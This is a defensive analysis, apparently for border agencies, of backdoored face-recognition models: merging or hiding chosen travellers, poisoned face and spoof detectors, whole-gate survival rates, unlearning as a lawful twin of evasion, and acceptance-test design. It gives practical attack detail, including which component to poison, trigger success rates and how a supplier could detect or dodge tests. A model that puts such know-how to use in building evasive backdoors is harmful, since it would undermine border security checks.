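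The planter needs photos of the people involved before he delivers the tampered file. He doesn't need to know the threshold, who else will be in the gallery, or which reference photos the agency holds. To merge two people, he needs photos of both, but one of them may not know about the plan. For example, he could merge his client with a stranger who looks like her, as long as she can later get the stranger's passport.

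These requirements suit a planned crossing. A state service knows which officer it wants to send abroad, and a criminal group may use the same courier for years. A smuggler who sells passage to whoever turns up is a poor fit, because each new client needs another change to the model. Someone who regularly installs updates could add clients as they came, but only by tampering with the system each time.

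An attacker can also serve only a limited number of clients. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, a workshop paper on defending against this attack, planted growing numbers of backdoors in one model. With 40 merged pairs, accuracy on other people fell from 99.8% to 89.8%, a drop that any sensible test would reveal. Hiding 40 people lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, but with more, the hidden people started to match their own photos again.

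A backdoor tied to a person also lasts only as long as the tampered model. If the vendor replaces that model with a newly trained one, the traveller cannot tell before she reaches the gate. A merged traveller would then fail the comparison while carrying someone else's passport, and a hidden traveller would match the watchlist.

### Checking each comparison as it happens

Khan and colleagues rely on the fact that the attack doesn't change the earlier layers. For each pair of images, their method estimates from an earlier layer whether the two faces belong to the same person, then does the same with the final embedding. A strong disagreement between the two estimates suggests tampering. To set it up, the defender needs 64 pairs of photos of the same person and 64 pairs of different people, but no clean copy of the model.

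The tests covered 1,000 models with one merged pair each and 1,000 models with four hidden people each. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary comparisons, the method caught 95.6% of merged comparisons and 92.0% of hidden ones. At one false alarm per 10,000, it caught 92.5% of merged comparisons.

At a group of gates with 10,000 travellers a day, the looser setting would produce about ten false alarms a day and the stricter one about one. Officers could handle either, since about 100 travellers a day already fail to match at a false non-match rate of 1%. The method would be especially useful against merging, because it can alert an officer to a traveller who has matched.

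The check has two serious weaknesses. Whoever planted the backdoor could defeat it by also altering the earlier layers. It also has trouble with lookalikes, the pairs most likely to fool an officer too, because the earlier layer's output may not clearly show whether they are the same person. The agency also needs a vendor willing to build the check into the product, since the agency can't work out an earlier layer's output from the final match score alone.

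### When the hiding is lawful

Some researchers want to hide people from face recognition for good reasons. Data-protection law may entitle a person to have a system stop recognising her. Deleting her photos and retraining the model doesn't achieve this, because an open-set extractor also recognises people who were not in its training data. Someone has to deliberately alter the model so that it fails to recognise her.

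In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, Zakharov (2025) trained a network to hide chosen people by pushing each person's photos apart. He hid ten people at a time and searched for them in large galleries with 75,000 added photos of other people. Their photos became much harder to retrieve as a group, but in most of these tests the closest match was still the right person 51% to 57% of the time, down from about 98%. An analyst who looks at the top candidate, whatever its score, would still find many of these people.

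In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested the idea under conditions closer to those of a border system, with a fixed threshold. They trained an extractor on photos of 100,000 people from the WebFace4M collection, then chose 1,000 other people for it to forget. After removing near-duplicate photos, they used 80% of each person's remaining photos for the forgetting and kept 20% to check whether the forgetting carried over to new photos. They repeated the experiment with 5,000 people.

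A backdoor that makes the system forget a person can succeed to two degrees. In *weak forgetting*, two photos of the person score below the threshold. In *strong forgetting*, their scores look just like those for photos of two different people, so even someone who studies the scores can't pick her out.

The table compares the original model with two of the tested methods, for 1,000 forgotten people. "Dispersion" is the stronger version of Zakharov's method, and "separate targets" is the best of the paper's own methods, which assigns each photo its own place in the embedding space. The match rates are measured at a false match rate of 0.01%. The searches used a gallery of about 53,000 people and a threshold at which one in 10,000 searches for an unenrolled person produced a match.

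| | Original | Dispersion | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people match, photos used in the forgetting | 91.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Forgotten people match, new photos | 91.2% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Other people match | 98.8% | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Search finds a forgotten person, new photos | 67.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Search finds another enrolled person | 74.4% | 64.9% | 55.3% |

The "other people" were also absent from the training data. Forgetting was strong only with the separate targets, and only when a comparison included a photo used in the process. About a third of forgotten pairs still matched under either method when the photos were new and the false match rate was a looser 1%.

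In the last row, large searches become much less accurate for everyone else, which a buyer might notice. But the size of this drop depended on the network. On a larger network of a newer design, the separate targets lowered the rate for other people only from 70.2% to 69.9%, and a search found a forgotten person only 3.7% of the time. A careful vendor could therefore hide 1,000 people with little loss of accuracy, whereas Zehavi and colleagues hid ten in one model.

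Agencies that hold several photos of a wanted person have a small advantage. Öztürk and colleagues averaged a forgotten person's embeddings into one stored template, which raised the share of new photos that matched it from 1% to 27% with the separate targets, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Averaging helped little in the large-gallery searches, which already used averaged templates. Watchlists are usually smaller and could use a looser threshold, so they may benefit more, but nobody has measured the effect of averaging on the backdoors of Zehavi and colleagues.

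#### The same change with a different purpose

Weak forgetting and a shattered class both aim to stop photos of a chosen person from matching each other while everyone else's continue to match. One example from Öztürk and colleagues is surveillance footage that no longer matches the photo in the person's identity document, which is also what someone on a watchlist would want. They call their work the opposite of a backdoor, because backdoors make a system accept a comparison it should reject, while forgetting makes it reject one it would otherwise accept. That is true of backdoors used for impersonation, but those used for evasion also make the system reject comparisons it would otherwise accept.

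The difference is who authorised the change, and the weights do not show this. Öztürk and colleagues found that each method shifts the scores of the remaining people in a recognisable way, so someone who knows how the original model's scores were distributed could tell that the model had changed. But the vendor could say it had honoured privacy requests, and the agency could not disprove this from the scores. The check by Khan and colleagues might not help either, because the forgetting methods retrain the whole network, including the earlier layers the check relies on.

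A wanted person might get a model altered without corrupting anyone. If a vendor lets members of the public ask its model to forget them, she could make the request herself, and an honest employee would carry it out. The vendor might make the change for a shop or a phone app and later build a border product from the same model. This route is hypothetical, but an agency can easily ask whether anyone has altered the model, or any model it descends from, to treat particular people differently.

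Border agencies have little lawful use for an extractor altered so that it can't recognise a particular person, since that traveller would fail to match her own passport at every gate. An agency that has to stop searching for someone can instead delete her photos and embeddings from its gallery, which leaves a record of the deletion in the database and doesn't change the model. A contract can therefore forbid changes aimed at particular people in any extractor supplied for border use, and treat any undeclared change of this kind as tampering, whatever its purpose. If the law requires a vendor to make such a change, the agency needs a record of who approved it and which model versions contain it. An independent body would have to hold the list of names, because a list of people the cameras can't recognise would be valuable to the people a watchlist is meant to find.

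## Checking whether a backdoor in one component defeats the whole gate

Most of the success rates so far come from tests of a single network, usually the extractor, which recognises faces. At a gate, an image reaches the extractor only if the detector finds a face in it and the spoof detector accepts that face as live. A trigger that always fools the extractor is of little use if the spoof detector rejects most people who wear it. But tampering with an earlier component can cause a false match even when the extractor is intact.

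Le Roux and colleagues tested both possibilities on complete systems in the version of their study accepted for a 2026 IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning. They built 20 systems from two face detectors, two spoof detectors and five extractors, and tried 15 attack scenarios with one backdoored network at a time.

The backdoor enters through a supplier's training data or finished model. As in the accomplice attack described earlier, an insider enrols with the trigger, and someone else later shows the same trigger to pass as the insider. At a border, the insider is the accomplice who applies for the passport.

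The triggers were either patches on part of the face or diffuse patterns spread faintly over the whole face. The researchers added both kinds digitally and say a diffuse pattern would be very hard to reproduce in real life.

### Multiplying the stages

The study's main measure is the survival rate, the product of three stage rates:

survival rate = *D* × *L* × *M*

*D* is the detector's average precision on faces that carry the trigger, a standard measure that also penalises false detections. *L* is the share of those faces that the spoof detector accepts as live. *M* is the share of pairs of different people, both carrying the trigger, that the extractor matches.

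The table shows five attacks on one of the 20 systems.

| Attack | Detector | Spoof detector | Extractor | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored face detector, diffuse trigger | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Backdoored spoof detector, glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Backdoored spoof detector, patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Backdoored extractor, patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
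| No backdoor, wearable mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

Multiplying the success rates at the three stages gives about 0.934 (0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983) for the backdoored face detector and about 0.198 (0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978) for the patch that triggers the extractor's backdoor. The extractor's backdoor works on nearly all the faces that reach it, but the spoof detector rejects about four in five before then. The wearable mask does slightly better without tampering with any network, so an attacker would gain little by corrupting a supplier to use the patch, except that the patch is smaller.

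In 16 of the 20 systems, the attack with the highest survival rate used a backdoored face detector. In the other four it used a backdoored spoof detector, so the extractor is not always the weakest part. All 20 attacks used diffuse triggers.

The low survival rate for the extractor is less reassuring than it looks, because the spoof detector stopped the attack by mistakenly rejecting live people with the patch. A more accurate detector should let them through. If the detector had accepted them as often as it accepted ordinary live faces (96.0% of the time), the survival rate would have been about 93%.

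The formula also includes the spoof detector only once, which suits a passport gate because the reference photo comes from the chip and no one checks it for liveness. If the insider had to enrol at a kiosk with the same detector and spoof detector, both images would have to pass. With one attempt at each, the rate for the patch would fall to (0.990 × 0.205)² × 0.978, or about 4%. It would fall much less if the insider could keep trying.

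### How a tampered detector causes a false match

A backdoor in the face detector can also make two people match, though the reason is less obvious. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia et al., 2025) describes two backdoors that can start this, and an attacker can plant either one by altering only the training data.

In a *face generation attack*, the detector reports the trigger pattern as a face, and the system crops the pattern and passes it on as the traveller's face. Two people who show the same pattern produce nearly the same crop, so even an extractor without a backdoor gives them a high similarity score. In a *landmark shift attack*, the detector finds the real face but puts the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places, so the alignment step twists the face instead of straightening it. The extractor was not trained on faces in this position and tends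 to produce similar features for different people's twisted faces. The 93.4% in the table comes from this attack.

Testing the detector alone would not expose either backdoor. The representative backdoored models in the detector paper had an average precision of 97.9% to 98.6% on ordinary faces, compared with 98.2% and 98.5% for the two clean models. The attacks succeeded 92.0% to 99.0% of the time.

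In the physical tests, the face generation attack did better than the landmark shift attack, the reverse of the result on edited images. With triggers printed on white paper, the face generation attack worked reliably, and its survival rate was above 95% when both people managed to use the same pattern. With the landmark shift attack, the reported positions flickered between the right and wrong places, and the researchers could not calculate a survival rate. The 93.4% therefore applies only to edited images and should not be used in a threat model as the chance of getting through a gate.

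The face generation attack is also difficult to use at a border because the accomplice's passport photo would have to show the printed pattern too. A passport office should reject such a photo at a glance. The gate's camera would also normally capture the traveller's real face, so software that stops when it finds two faces might catch the attack.

The success of either attack also depends on where the reference embedding comes from. If the gate runs the passport photo through the same tampered detector as the live image, the trigger can affect both images. If a central service has already computed the embedding with a different detector, the tampered detector distorts only the live image, and the match should usually fail. A threat model should therefore record which software processes each image.

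Le Roux and colleagues suggest running a second, independently trained face detector as a defence and comparing the results. They also suggest simple geometric rules, such as checking that the eyes are above the nose. Both would need few resources, but the paper doesn't test them. The geometric rule should catch an eye swapped with a corner of the mouth, but might miss a moderate rotation that keeps the features in order.

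### One spoof detector stops an attack that another lets through

The landmark shift attack from the table survived 82% to 94% of the time in the ten systems that used a spoof detector called AENet. It survived only 0.7% to 1.6% of the time in the ten that used a different detector, MobileNetV2. AENet accepted nearly all of the twisted faces, while MobileNetV2 accepted only about 2%.

With the same face detector, MobileNetV2 also wrongly rejected more live faces without a trigger than AENet did (14.6% compared with 4.0%). At gates handling 10,000 travellers a day, that would send about 1,460 people to an officer instead of 400. MobileNetV2 also failed to stop the other detector attack, face generation with a diffuse trigger. That attack survived 73% to 84% of the time in the ten systems with MobileNetV2, slightly more often than the 68% to 72% with AENet. An agency therefore can't assume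 that a spoof detector that stops one detector backdoor will stop another.

The patch on the extractor, by contrast, survived 18% to 21% of the time in every system.

### A mislabelled table and a loose threshold

The 4.0% and 14.6% above depend on a correction to the paper's results table. The column for how the spoof detector treats clean faces is labelled "false rejection rate" and lists 96.0% for the untampered system, which would mean that the system rejects nearly every honest traveller. The detector paper reports a rejection rate of 4.0% for the same combination, so the 96.0% is almost certainly the share of live faces that pass.

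The extractor's column for clean faces has the same heading and appears to be mislabelled too. A July 2025 version of the study labels averages of the same numbers as false match rates. If they are false match rates, the extractor in the system above matched 3.7% of pairs of strangers with no trigger present, which is 74 times the 0.05% that the Entry/Exit System rules allow. The strictest of the five extractors matched 0.7%, which is 14 times the limit.

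This affects some attacks much more than others. The next table compares different extractors used with the same face detector and AENet. The last two columns give the share of triggered pairs that the extractor matched.

| Extractor | Strangers matched without a trigger | Glasses, backdoored spoof detector | Patch, backdoored extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 0.7% | 23.8% | 95.6% |
| ResNet50 | 1.8% | 30.8% | 97.2% |
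| MobileFaceNet | 3.7% | 62.5% | 97.8% |
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 4.4% | 47.1% | 97.5% |
| RobFaceNet | 14.0% | 80.0% | 97.9% |

In the glasses attack, the extractor has no backdoor and matches two people only because the same digital glasses cover part of both faces. It makes this mistake more often when the match threshold is loose. The threshold hardly affects a backdoored extractor, which has learned to link faces that carry the patch. At a proper border threshold, the glasses attack would probably do worse than 23.8% at this stage, while the patch attack's success rate might drop only slightly. Some of the apparent advantage of attacking the spoof detector may therefore come from thresholds that no border agency should accept.

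### A picture of the passport's owner

The survival rate counts only matches between different people who both display the trigger, so it also omits the most direct use of a backdoored spoof detector. An impostor with a stolen passport could show the camera a picture of the passport's owner. If the backdoor makes the spoof detector accept the picture as live, an extractor without a backdoor will probably match it to the passport photo, because both show the same person. This attack needs no accomplice and no trigger in the passport.

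The patch on the spoof detector has a survival rate of only 1.2%, because it doesn't make different people look alike. The more relevant figure here is 43.3%, the share of pictures carrying the patch that the spoof detector accepted. Anyone watching would see a traveller holding up a photo or a screen, but an unattended gate doesn't have that protection.

Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, planted a backdoor of this kind by hiding the features of one chosen spoof, a recording of a person's face on a screen, in training images of live faces. The altered images looked almost unchanged and kept their correct label, "live", so someone checking the training data by eye would probably have noticed nothing. A spoof detector trained on these images learned to accept the chosen spoof.

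They tested two spoof detectors on two public video collections, one with 165 people and one with 55. The error rate below is the average of the share of spoofs accepted and the share of live faces rejected.

| Spoof detector and test | Error rate before | Error rate after | Chosen spoof accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, 165 people, trained on prints and tested on screens | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
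| PatchNet, 165 people, changes of pose and expression | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| PatchNet, 55 people, change of camera | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues' table shows the error rate rising by half in the STDN test, although they write that it hardly changed. A buyer who could compare that detector with a clean version would have reason to reject it. The first PatchNet result is more worrying because the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy slightly improved.

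All three results required the attacker to replace at least half of the live training images. That is realistic for a company that supplies most of the data, but not for a minor contributor. The attacker also has to choose the spoof in advance, which suits a plan built around one known passport holder better than a trade in stolen passports. The experiment tested each collection with a single spoof and had no extractor, so it doesn't show how often the spoof would then match a passport.

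### Backdoors that vanish or spread in the assembled system

Some backdoors that work on a single network fail in a complete system. In one of the spoof detector attacks by Le Roux and colleagues, the trigger was a finely detailed pattern computed for the network. It worked every time on the spoof detector alone, but in the system used for the first table, the detector accepted only 7.0% of spoofs with the pattern, compared with 7.9% without it. The researchers suspect that alignment destroyed the fine detail.

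The opposite happened to one GhostFaceNetV2 extractor. It scored 98.9% on a standard test of face pairs, the same as a clean extractor, but in the complete systems it matched more than 98% of strangers without any trigger. The researchers suggest that alignment sets off the backdoor by adding something to every image, such as grey padding at the edges. One of their larger tests of the extractor alone also revealed the fault, so better component testing could have caught it. An agency would also have noticed it within minutes by trying the assembled gate on a few dozen people.

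That extractor came from the failed attempts to build master faces. The highest success rate in those attempts was 15.2%, on the least accurate of the five extractor designs, and no attempt exceeded 1.5% on the most accurate design. Several of the resulting networks still worked as all-to-one backdoors when both people displayed the trigger, so someone who failed to build a master face could still sell the network to a buyer with an accomplice.

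### From a webcam to an old passport photo

In the camera test with an everyday object, about 70% of same-day attempts and about 20% of attempts across days got through. The same backdoor worked every time on digital images. The camera system combined a webcam, AENet and a backdoored extractor. Nine rounds of photos of the ten volunteers gave more than 50 pairs of different people per day.

The 50 pairs aren't independent, because they are all drawn from the same ten people. Even if they were, a same-day result of 70% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 56% to 81%.

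The same-day result still shows that the 19.8% from the digital patch is not an upper limit. Because 70% of attempts got through the whole system, AENet must have accepted at least 70% of the faces, compared with 20.5% with the digital patch. A real object in front of a real person may look more natural to a spoof detector than a pattern pasted into a photo.

For a passport gate, the 20% figure is the better starting point. It may be too high, because the test used the same camera on both days, whereas a passport photo and a gate's picture usually come from different cameras. But the photo's age may matter less than it does for an honest traveller, because the accomplice could keep the same object for ten years, while a face changes over that time. An attacker who prepared the backdoor for more varied conditions might also see a smaller drop in success.

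A 20% chance is still 400 times the false match rate that the Entry/Exit System rules allow. Even so, four in five travellers carrying someone else's passport would fail and face an officer. If a gate allowed three attempts and each had an independent 20% chance, about 49% of these travellers would get through. Attempts a few seconds apart use the same passport photo and nearly the same lighting, so the extra attempts would probably help less than this.

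### Adding an image-quality check

When the researchers placed an image-quality check before the spoof detector, backdoors in the extractor still had survival rates of 51.3% with a patch, 45.1% with a mask pattern and 29.8% with a diffuse trigger.

The increase from 19.8% in the earlier test to 51.3% in this one does not show that the quality check made the patch more dangerous, because the two tests must have differed in some other way. The spoof detector accepted 59.4% of patched faces in this test, against 20.5% before. The quality check let through 90.3% of patched faces, so even if the spoof detector would have rejected every face the check removed, the detector's acceptance rate could have risen only to about 23%.

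### How far the results apply to a border

The uncontrolled test photos are more like images from a walk-through checkpoint than from a gate where travellers stop, and none of the experiments used border equipment. Some commercial gates may have infrared or depth cameras, which might not pick up a pattern that works in an ordinary colour image.

The researchers acknowledge that spoof detection is the weakest part of their study. Their detectors only sort faces into "live" and "spoof", because the researchers lacked the private data and specialist methods that companies use. A commercial product could be harder to fool with a picture and, for the reason given earlier, more likely to accept a live person wearing a trigger. Survival rates at a real gate could therefore be higher or lower than those in the study.

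The researchers also didn't look for the best version of each attack or include systems with two backdoored networks. A supplier of both the spoof detector and the extractor could train them to accept the same trigger, which would remove the obstacle that stopped most of the patched faces. Buying the two networks from different companies gives less protection if both companies get their training data from the same source.

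## Testing accuracy at delivery

Before an agency accepts a face recogniser, it can run the product on images the supplier has never seen and compare the error rates with those in the contract. This acceptance test shows how often the gates will turn away honest travellers and how often they will let through a random stranger with someone else's passport. It can also detect badly made backdoors, such as the conventional ones that Voth and colleagues tried, which greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

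An accuracy test catches sabotage that is always active. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a network that many users train together, in which poisoning a tenth of the data made the network misclassify one category 99% of the time. They expect ordinary test images to reveal this, because the network fails on that category for everyone. A backdoor stays inactive until the attacker's condition occurs, and keeping the test images private doesn't make them more likely to contain that condition.

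### What the American tests measure

The best-known accuracy test is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which the US standards institute, NIST, offers free to developers worldwide. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, many public and private contracts treat a NIST evaluation as a minimum or explicitly require one. The FRTE was previously called the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* confirms that the procedures for taking part did not change with the name, so the older documents still apply.

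A developer sends NIST a compiled library with the trained network inside. NIST can run the library but gets no account of how it works, so it has only query access. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that NIST trains nothing and forbids the software to adapt to the test images, because customers almost always use such products as delivered. In the 1:1 test, the library turns each image into a "template" and then compares two templates to produce a similarity score. The template usually contains an embedding, but the developer chooses its format, as *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies.

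The test photos include visa and passport-style portraits, police mugshots, border-crossing photos and uncontrolled snapshots. NIST also compares photos of different types, partly because passport gates do the same. It reports error rates for whole collections, groups of people and types of image, along with speed, template size, memory use and how often the software fails to produce a template.

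These measures do not cover hidden behaviour. NIST reserves the right to report "any anomalous behavior", and if it catches software trying to contact a server, it stops all of that developer's tests and deletes the reports. Neither rule amounts to a search for backdoors. In June, Patrick Grother of NIST gave a talk on the state of the field, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). The attacks it covers are fake faces shown to the camera, images injected behind it, evasion and morphed photos, all of which work against a recogniser with no backdoor. His slides also describe the benchmarks as neither certification nor procurement, so a good NIST score does not certify to a buyer that the software is secure.

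An agency also learns little from the score about who made the software. NIST does not allow anonymous entries, and it asks for an organisational email address and a "non-trivial web presence", but these requirements fall far short of vetting a supplier. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, which the trade press called a "mystery" American developer, rose up the 1:N ranking in September, soon after a strong 1:1 debut. There is no sign of anything wrong with its software, but a border agency would need to know much more about the company than its ranking. The entry rule that NIST added in October also concerns accuracy, requiring newcomers to the 1:N test to first reach a minimum standard in the 1:1 test (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*,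 2026).

### The odds of meeting a backdoor by chance

Suppose a backdoor affects one particular person, and a tester draws 100,000 people at random from the world's 8 billion. The chance that she is among them is

100,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 / 80,000.

If the backdoor keeps the system from matching her, the test also needs two photos of her. At a false non-match rate of 1%, her failure to match would be one more among about 1,000 ordinary failures.

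If the backdoor merges two people, the test has to include both. The chance of that is roughly

(1 / 80,000)² ≈ 1.6 in 10 billion.

An agency that drew a new sample every day would wait more than 17 million years, on average, for one that contained the pair. If it sampled only its own travellers, and both partners were among 50 million of them, the chance of being included would rise to 1 in 500 for each partner and 1 in 250,000 for the pair. The pair would still be unlikely to appear, and the test would also have to compare the two partners with each other.

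For a visible trigger, suppose that one image in 10,000 happens to contain it and that both images need it, as in an all-to-one backdoor. A random pair of different people then has a 1 in 100 million chance of showing the trigger twice. For a 95% chance of at least one such pair among *n* independent pairs, the tester needs

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^*n* ≥ 0.95,

which gives an *n* of about 300 million.

Testing 300 million pairs would take 600 million photos if every pair used two new ones. Comparing every photo with every other takes far fewer, though the pairs are then no longer independent. With 25,000 photos there are more than 300 million pairs, but at least two of the photos must contain the trigger, and the chance of that is only about 71%. The chance reaches 95% at about 47,500 photos. NIST's time limits are 1.5 seconds to make a template and a tenth of a millisecond to compare two, so a single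 processor core working at those limits would get through all 47,500 photos and their comparisons in a little over two days.

Noticing the result is harder. Those 47,500 photos make about 1.1 billion pairs, so even a very strict threshold, with a false match rate of one in a million, would produce about 1,100 false matches. The backdoor would add around 11 on average. A tester who looked into them could explain them without suspecting a backdoor. Grother lists twins, siblings and people registered under two identities as the usual causes of high scores between supposedly different people, and a merged pair would look exactly like one person registered twice.

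A test can also expose a trigger when an honest traveller wears it and fails to match her own photo taken without it. Only one of the two images needs to contain the trigger, so about 30,000 genuine comparisons give a 95% chance of seeing such a rejection. But it would be a single rejection among about 300 ordinary ones.

Tests with live volunteers are much smaller. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the TSA's checkpoint units on more than 1,600 people, and both photo capture and matching succeeded more than 99% of the time, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says*. This is a serious test of ordinary performance, but if each volunteer was photographed once, the chance that two of 1,600 would happen to show a one-in-10,000 trigger is only about 1%. DHS also said that its tests of some border uses could reliably detect only differences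 of 5% or more between groups of people, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. By comparison, the largest loss of accuracy that Zehavi and colleagues measured with a single backdoor was 0.19 percentage points.

### Testing the conditions an attacker might choose

A tester can greatly improve these odds by photographing people with likely triggers instead of waiting for one to appear. Suppose 50 volunteers each pose with the same 40 objects, such as glasses, hats, scarves and stickers. That takes 2,000 photos and gives 1,225 pairs of different people for each object. At a false match rate of 0.05%, a network without a backdoor should match fewer than one of those pairs on average. If one object is the trigger for an all-to-one backdoor, most of its 1,225 pairs should match. Even if the trigger worked only 20% of the time, as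 in the different-day camera test by Le Roux and colleagues, the tester would see about 245 matches, so a test can expose a trigger that is too unreliable for a smuggler to use.

Networks without a backdoor also make mistakes when an object covers much of the face, so the agency should compare each object with similar ones. If every large pair of sunglasses causes a few false matches, the network probably has an ordinary weakness. If one pair causes hundreds and the others almost none, the agency should stop the purchase and investigate. The photos also have to be good, because Grother shows that strangers' faces can match when the image is only 32 by 24 pixels, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera.

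The same volunteers can smile, raise their eyebrows or put on makeup, and the tester can compare each new photo with the volunteer's plain portrait. If one of these changes triggered an all-to-one backdoor, nearly all 50 volunteers would stop matching their own portraits. This check would also expose a backdoor that made anyone with the trigger match one person's ordinary photo, even if that person were not in the test. It would miss the kind Unnervik and colleagues studied, in which the trigger works only for a chosen impostor.

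Detecting a person-specific backdoor requires testing the system on particular people, and an agency's watchlist already names those it most wants to recognise. If the agency holds three photos of everyone on the list, it can check that the system matches each person's photos to one another. If the backdoor hides someone, nearly all of that person's photos would fail to match, whereas an ordinary failure usually comes from one bad photo. The agency can then run any suspicious set through another company's recogniser, which should match the photos easily if they are good enough.

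Merged pairs are harder to find because the partner is probably not on the list. The agency could compare its watchlist with all the passport photos it holds. With 10,000 listed people and 10 million photos, that would take 100 billion comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, it would produce about 100,000 false matches, too many for people to review. Checking only the 100 most important names would produce about 1,000. Such a test exposes the watchlist to the supplier's software, so it should run on an isolated machine that the supplier cannot reach afterwards.

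The test closest to real use compares old passport photos with live images from the gates. It checks whether the threshold is right and whether the assembled system works. In a trial of a touchless checkpoint, for example, DHS found a non-malicious fault in the software that checked whether a photo contained a face. The matching worked well, but this software was right only 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of travellers.

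Testers need a realistic baseline for the results, because ageing causes many failures in systems without a backdoor. In one of Grother's examples, an algorithm searched for people who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier and missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men.

| Test images | Backdoors it could expose | Backdoors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several photos of each person on the watchlist | A listed person who is hidden; two listed people who are merged | Anyone not on the list; a listed person merged with an unlisted partner; visible triggers |
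| Volunteers with common accessories and expressions, against their own plain photos | Any tested trigger that works for everyone | Untested objects; triggers that work for one impostor; hidden or merged people |
| Different volunteers sharing an accessory | An all-to-one backdoor that uses one of the tested objects | The same as in the row above |
| Old passport photos against live images | Badly made backdoors that damage ordinary accuracy or misfire in the assembled system | Nearly all well-made ones |

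Any of these tests that compared strangers would reveal a master face, but only if its owner were among the people in the photos. The tests are most likely to miss backdoors triggered by specific objects. A backdoor may not respond to objects that resemble its trigger, as Chen, Liu and colleagues found with glasses, so a box of 40 common accessories covers only a small part of what an attacker could choose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can also provably build a backdoor that no practical amount of query testing will find.

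Legal and privacy rules make real face images hard to obtain, so testers may want to use computer-generated faces instead of volunteers. One collection that Apila used contains document-style and live images of 14,889 invented people. Such faces can help with preliminary tests of drawn-on accessories, although real and digital sunglasses gave very different results in open-set tests by Voth and colleagues. Computer-generated faces cannot reveal a backdoor that affects a real person, because these collections contain no real people.

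### When the supplier knows the test

A supplier who has the test images can make a mediocre network look accurate on them. Gu and colleagues note that public models often come with test data, which a customer may use to check the model. Whoever tampered with the model will have had the same data. NIST keeps its images secret and normally accepts one submission from each developer every four months, partly to slow developers who tune their software to the results. It also paused its tests until September 2025 to update its computers and bring in new images, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

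For a targeted test, the list of conditions needs more protection than the faces. A planter who knows which 40 objects the agency uses can choose another, and one who knows that it tests only watchlisted people can hide someone not yet on the watchlist. An agency should change the objects from one test to the next and withhold both the list of conditions and the detailed results from the supplier. It should also find out where its test photos come from, because photos bought from a company that supplies training data to vendors may not be private.

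The software may also be able to detect when it is being tested. A product under test may run on a different machine, or receive thousands of images in an hour from a folder instead of a camera. Ordinary program code around the network could respond to these signs, so some of the testing should use a real gate running in the same mode as for travellers.

### Testing the version that is installed

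A good result applies only to the version tested. NIST publishes each result under the developer's name and a three-digit number that goes up with every submission, so a buyer can ask which number corresponds to the product on offer. The product may not match any of them, since the entries in NIST's 1:N test are prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers (NIST, 2020).

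Before its main test, NIST runs the software on a small set of images and confirms that the templates and scores are identical to those the developer got. An agency could adapt this check by saving the exact scores for a few hundred pairs during the acceptance test, then running the same pairs on each installed gate. This is far more sensitive than measuring accuracy again. Hiding one person with the method of Zehavi and colleagues hardly affects accuracy on other people, but it would shift many of their scores by around 0.002, which is easy to see when the scores should be identical. The product must report its scores for the check to work, and the comparison must allow for tiny rounding differences between machines. The check would not catch software that kept the original network for ordinary images and used another only when the attacker's condition was met.

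If the scores differ and nobody authorised an update, the agency knows something has changed since acceptance. Identical scores are weaker evidence, because a model that already had a backdoor at acceptance would reproduce its old scores.

An authorised update is supposed to change the scores, so the agency has to repeat the acceptance test afterwards, including the targeted parts. Grother lists outdated algorithms as a risk in themselves and advises agencies to write regular replacement into their contracts, so skipping updates is not a good way to avoid retesting. Each replacement may remove an old backdoor or introduce a new one, so the contract should also set aside time and money for testing it.

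Tests on installed gates need images that many systems do not keep. The TSA's units normally delete a traveller's photo after the match, but officials told Nextgov that the agency can make them log data for testing and already does limited testing in the field. Logged photos of ordinary travellers can help track error rates. To look for backdoors, the agency would still have to send its own volunteers through the gate with the test objects, without telling the supplier the date.

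## Inspecting the model for a backdoor

Inspection methods search for the trigger or for traces that the tampering left in the network, so unlike accuracy tests, they don't rely on a test image happening to set off the backdoor. An agency's choice of method depends on what the vendor will hand over. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* compares ten earlier methods, eight of which need the network's weights. Researchers had tried only one of the ten on open-set recognition, the kind a border gate needs.

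### Screening images with query access

An agency that can't inspect a network's internals can still examine its input images. STRIP, a method from 2019, blends each incoming image with other photos and runs the blends through the network. For an ordinary face, the output varies from blend to blend. If the output stays the same, something in the image other than the face may be determining it. According to *From Detection to Correction*, STRIP lowers accuracy on clean images by about 2% and is less effective against natural-looking triggers. It also requires a network that picks its output from a fixed list, which an extractor doesn't do.

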